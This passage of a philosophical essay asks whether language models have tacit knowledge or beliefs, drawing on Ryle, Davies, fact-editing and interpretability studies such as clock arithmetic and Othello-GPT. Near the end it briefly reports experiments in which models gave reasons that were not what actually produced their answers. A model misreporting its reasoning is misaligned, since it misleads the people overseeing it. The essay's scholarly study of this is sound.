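In the 1940s, the philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued against the idea that doing something intelligently means first considering a rule and then applying it. Considering a rule is itself something people do well or badly, so if doing it well meant first considering another rule, nobody could ever begin. Ryle concluded that knowing how to do something is different from knowing facts about it. A boy can learn chess by watching games and noticing which of his own moves other players reject, and still be unable to state the rules.

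Neural network researchers had an obvious reason to like this idea. In 1986, David Rumelhart and James McClelland trained a network to turn English verbs into the past tense. It learned from pairs such as "walk" and "walked" and could then handle many verbs it had not been trained on, although it contained no explicit rule "add -ed". Its weights gave it an ability without seeming to store any facts it could look up.

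Intellectualists reply that know-how is knowledge of facts. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued in 2001 that someone knows how to ride a bicycle if she knows, of some way of riding, that it is a way for her to ride. She also has to think of that way of riding practically, because pointing at a cyclist and thinking "I could do it like that" isn't enough. They answer Ryle's regress with Carl Ginet's example. Someone who turns a knob to open a door knows that turning it opens the door, but rarely stops to consider this.

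Neither account transfers easily to a learned space. Know-how belongs to whoever does the performing, and a network's step from its vector for France to its vector for Paris isn't a performance like Hannah's. A system can carry out a process without knowing how to do it, as people do when they digest food. Answering questions about capitals is a better candidate for know-how, and the arrangement of the vectors would be part of the explanation of how the model does it. An intellectualist would add that the model must know some fact about how to answer, so we would still need to find out whether any of its states amounts to knowing a fact.

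It also matters which ability we have in mind. The taxi model trained on exact shortest routes does well on new journeys but can't cope with detours. At most, it knows how to list directions, and it hardly knows how to get around Manhattan. The random-walk model comes closer because it uses stored links between particular intersections to keep track of where it is. Its ability to find the way depends on a body of information about streets, so we don't have to choose between describing what it has as an ability or as information.

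### Between stating a rule and conforming to it

Martin Davies's 1990 notion of tacit knowledge lies between explicit knowledge of a rule and mere conformity to it. As Budding explains, a system has explicit knowledge of a rule if it contains a statement of the rule and retrieves it, as a database does. It conforms to a rule if its outputs fit the rule, whatever produces them. Conformity is a weak requirement, since a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs might conform equally well to "pointy ears mean cat" and "slit pupils mean cat".

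Davies requires three things for tacit knowledge. The system's inputs and outputs must have meanings (semantic description). Inputs that follow a common pattern must produce their outputs through a common cause (causal systematicity). And those inputs must share some property that triggers that cause (syntactic structure).

The two toy networks for capitals both give the right answers, but only one is causally systematic. In the network with arbitrary codes, setting the weight between France and Paris to zero doesn't change the answers for Spain and China. In the network with an arrangement, a single offset produces all three answers, so changing it changes all three. That offset is a common cause for the step from country to capital, which the first network lacks. Positional structure can therefore be the kind of structure Davies's account requires.

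The example also helps with an objection that W. V. Quine raised against Noam Chomsky's claim that speakers tacitly know the rules of grammar. Quine asked what makes one set of rules the right one if different sets fit everything a speaker says and the speaker can't state any of them. Davies can answer that the systems differ inside, and that interventions can reveal the difference.

Davies himself thought that networks with distributed representations don't meet the requirement of syntactic structure. A symbolic program uses the same symbol for coffee wherever it occurs, but a network's pattern for "coffee" in "a cup of coffee" may differ from its pattern in "drinking coffee". If no pattern is common to all inputs about coffee, nothing ensures that those inputs engage the same cause.

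Budding replies that tacit knowledge doesn't require identical patterns. Transformers place words with similar meanings close together, and she argues that this lets them recognise similar inputs and process them in similar ways. Closeness makes a common cause more likely but doesn't guarantee one, since a network can draw a boundary between two nearby points. But transformers can meet even Davies's original requirement at the first step, because the embedding table supplies the same vector for "coffee" in every sentence. The requirement is harder to meet in later layers, where context changes that vector, and for different words that mean the same thing.

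### Does editing a fact reveal a common cause?

Budding's evidence for causal systematicity comes from Meng and colleagues' fact editing. If a single cause produces every answer about where the Eiffel Tower is, changing it should change all those answers and leave answers about the Brandenburg Gate alone. The edits mostly had this effect. She calls the evidence preliminary, partly because Hase and colleagues found that edits also work in layers where tracing doesn't locate the fact. She concludes that tracing may miss the common cause, or that the cause may be spread over several layers.

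An edit can override the rest of the model, so it may add a common cause where the model had previously used a separate route for each way of asking the question. The edits do show that differently worded sentences about the tower produce activations similar enough for one new link to respond to them all. That is better evidence for syntactic structure, which Davies thought networks lacked, than for causal systematicity. Researchers could test for causal systematicity by disabling the part that normally supplies the answer and checking whether all the answers about the tower's location fail together.

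Chalmers (2025) points out in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that after an edit moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the prompt "Rome has a tower called" doesn't produce "Eiffel Tower". He adds that models seem to handle "cheese" and "fromage" quite separately. So the edit changes the model's output for only some of the sentences that involve the fact.

Clock arithmetic gives a clearer case of tacit knowledge. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes how Nanda's group separated the network's two ways of getting answers. They disabled the components that add angles to isolate what the network had memorised, then disabled everything else to test the angle-adding components alone. By the end of training, a single mechanism, angle addition, was producing the answers, including answers to sums the network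 had never trained on. The network contains no explicit statement of the rule for clock arithmetic, but this one geometric procedure corresponds to it.

### Features, facts and principles

Beckmann and Queloz take understanding to be a grasp of connections, and they distinguish three tiers of it in language models.

Conceptual understanding connects different descriptions of the same thing. Claude 3 Sonnet has a direction in its activation space that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, and reaches its highest values only for that bridge. When researchers set the activation along this direction to ten times its normal maximum, Claude answered a question about its own physical form by saying it was the bridge.

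State-of-the-world understanding connects features into facts, such as that the bridge is in San Francisco, and can track changes, as Othello-GPT does with its board. Principled understanding replaces many separate facts with one procedure that generates them, as in clock arithmetic.

Geometry matters to a different degree in each tier. A direction can represent the Golden Gate Bridge regardless of which directions lie near it. For facts, Beckmann and Queloz describe weights that lead from one direction to another, which is more like a table of links than a map. They also found that Othello-GPT's directions for neighbouring squares lie close together and form a rough grid. But they haven't tested whether the model uses this grid, and Li's group had found a fainter one even with probes trained on random projections of the moves.

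In clock arithmetic, the geometry produces the answer. The network worked with a clock of 113 numbers, on which 55 + 71 = 13. It scores each candidate by the cosine of the angle between that candidate and the sum. Neighbouring numbers on such a clock are only about 3° apart, so on one circle a wrong answer can score almost as high as the right one. The network therefore adds the same numbers on five circles, which turn at different speeds. Two circles, with speeds chosen for illustration, are enough to show why this helps:

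| Candidate answer | Slow circle | Circle ten times as fast | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 too high | 0.998 | 0.849 | 1.85 |
| 11 too high | 0.819 | 0.986 | 1.80 |

The fast circle separates the right answer from its neighbours, and the slow one rules out distant numbers that happen to line up on the fast one.

Ilker Yildirim and the philosopher L. A. Paul instead distinguish "instrumental knowledge", which is tied to the task of producing the right words, from the "worldly" knowledge that people have. They credit language models with the first and suggest that models may also have some of the second. Goddu, Noë and Thompson write in *LLMs don't know anything* that Yildirim and Paul treat appropriate outputs as evidence that a model has inferred the structure of its task, which may in turn reflect real things and processes. Worldly knowledge would presumably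 require at least Beckmann and Queloz's second tier. Appropriate outputs are weak evidence of that, as the shortest-route taxi model shows, so the case for worldly knowledge must rest mainly on what researchers find inside a model.

### Can a position have a proposition as its content?

Knowing that something is the case takes more than having a concept. Chalmers points out that if a model's concepts of killing and humans are both active, it could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Representing a whole proposition isn't enough either, because a model could have different propositional attitudes towards it, such as believing it, having it as a goal or supposing it for the sake of argument. Chalmers locates lasting attitudes in a network's weights and currently active ones in its activations. So a model could believe that Paris is the capital of France while processing a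 recipe, much as a person can believe it while asleep.

Chalmers describes one way for a network to join concepts into a proposition. Feng and colleagues gave a model short texts about people and where they live. One probe identified names in the model's activations, another identified countries, and a third matched each name to a country. If Greg lives in Italy, the vectors for "Greg" and "Italy" have matching values in a small part of the space. Closeness among colours represents similarity, but here it links a person to a country, much as grammar links words in a sentence. This suggests that positions can encode sentence-like as well as map-like structure.

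Maps can have propositional content in a looser sense. Chalmers counts map-like states as "generalised propositional attitudes" because we can specify their content as the set of possible situations in which they are accurate. The traveller's first map of the three towns is accurate only if Cedar is 5 km from Alder, so its content includes that proposition, although no mark on the map is devoted to that distance.

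This way of assigning content is generous, because a set of situations includes every consequence of the map, however hard it is to derive. The traveller may never have worked out the distance from Alder to Cedar, for example. Generalised attitudes are also easy to have. Chalmers thinks even a thermostat plausibly represents that the temperature is 60 degrees and has a goal of 70. He introduces these attitudes partly so that researchers can study models without first deciding whether models have minds. Showing that a network's arrangement can be true or false may therefore show only that the network represents things in the sense that a thermostat does.

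### Standards for belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) ask for more than positional structure. They look for an internal state of the model that marks a sentence as true or false and helps determine what the model writes. To count as belief-like, the state should do well on accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use, all of which come in degrees.

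Accuracy means that the marks are mostly right on questions where we would expect the model to have true beliefs. If they weren't, beliefs couldn't help explain why the model performs so well. But researchers can test accuracy only on settled questions, where truth coincides with many other properties, such as being easy to check online. A probe that detects one of these properties instead of truth may fail on new kinds of sentences, as the truth probes did on negated ones.

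Coherence requires the marks to fit together. "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup" should get the same mark, and the marks should extend to sentences built with "and" or "not". We can test this without knowing the facts. For example, the number of stars in the Milky Way is either even or odd, so a model shouldn't reject both. Coherence isn't enough by itself either, because marks that track what most Westerners believe might also be coherent.

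Uniformity requires the same kind of mark to work for every subject. A direction that stood for truth in sentences about cities but falsehood in sentences about numbers would not meet this condition. Use requires the marks to guide the model's behaviour.

An arrangement of countries and capitals falls short mainly on coherence. It can place Paris at the country-to-capital offset from France, but it has no obvious way to represent "Paris is not the capital of France" or "The capital is Paris or Lyon". A model could use the arrangement to judge such sentences, for example by checking how close France plus the offset is to Paris and reversing the result for "not". The belief-like state would then be the judgment, and the arrangement would be the information it was based on. So even if a model has beliefs about capitals, we shouldn't expect to find them in the positions of the embeddings alone.

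### Concepts, reasons and knowers

It is debatable whether "tacit knowledge" should be called knowledge. Budding acknowledges that knowing the capital of France seems to require concepts of France and of a capital, whereas speakers can follow a rule of grammar without having the concepts to state it. She leaves open whether tacit knowledge is knowledge in any stronger sense. *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026) notes that people have asked similar questions about animals and infants.

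The philosopher Gareth Evans suggested that beliefs, unlike tacit states, can serve many purposes. A rat that avoids a food that once made it ill has a state that serves only to keep it away from that food, while a person who believes the food is poisonous can avoid it, warn a friend or murder an enemy with it. Language models do better than the rat on this test. After researchers edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Berlin, it described passing the Brandenburg Gate on a walk to the tower. But editing a model to place the tower in Rome doesn't help it name a tower in Rome, so the new information is less widely available than a person's belief would be.

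Justification is a harder requirement. Someone who looks at a stopped clock when it happens to be right has a true belief but not knowledge. A network seems to be in a similar position if it takes a rough step from a country towards the region of capital cities and happens to land nearest the right one. Some philosophers think a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process. The clock-arithmetic network does very well by this standard. The vector sums on Llama-2's activations gave the wrong capital for a fair number of countries, so on their own they look too unreliable for knowledge.

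A model can contain a reliable process and still answer in some other way. Beckmann and Queloz describe language models as a "motley mix of mechanisms" that work in parallel. In one of their examples, a circuit correctly follows the logical form of an argument, but other mechanisms that respond to content can override it. The model is less likely to accept a valid argument whose premises are absurd, such as "All vegetations are institutions." When it accepts a valid argument with sensible premises, it may do so only because the conclusion is plausible. We would need to know which mechanism produced a given answer to credit the model with knowledge in that case.

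Other philosophers hold that knowers must have access to their reasons. Language models readily give reasons, but Chalmers cites experiments in which those reasons were often not what had led to their answers. We therefore can't take a model's explanation as proof that it has the justification it describes. People also misreport their reasons, however, so the experiments don't settle whether models have knowledge.

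Goddu and colleagues object more fundamentally that Yildirim and Paul, by crediting language models with knowledge, treat them as agents when they are only models. A climate model contains a great deal of information about the weather, but the meteorologists who use it are the ones who know about the weather. This objection doesn't affect attributions of tacit knowledge in Davies's sense, which are claims about causes inside a system and don't require a knower. It does count against moving from "this network has a common cause for its answers about capitals" to "this network knows the capitals".

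The strength of the objection depends on what the system does. Herrmann and Levinstein wrote in 2024 that language models don't engage in long-term planning, but current models often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, which involves acting on information over many steps. Climate models don't do this, so the comparison with them fits current language models less well than it fits a network that only completes "The capital of France is".
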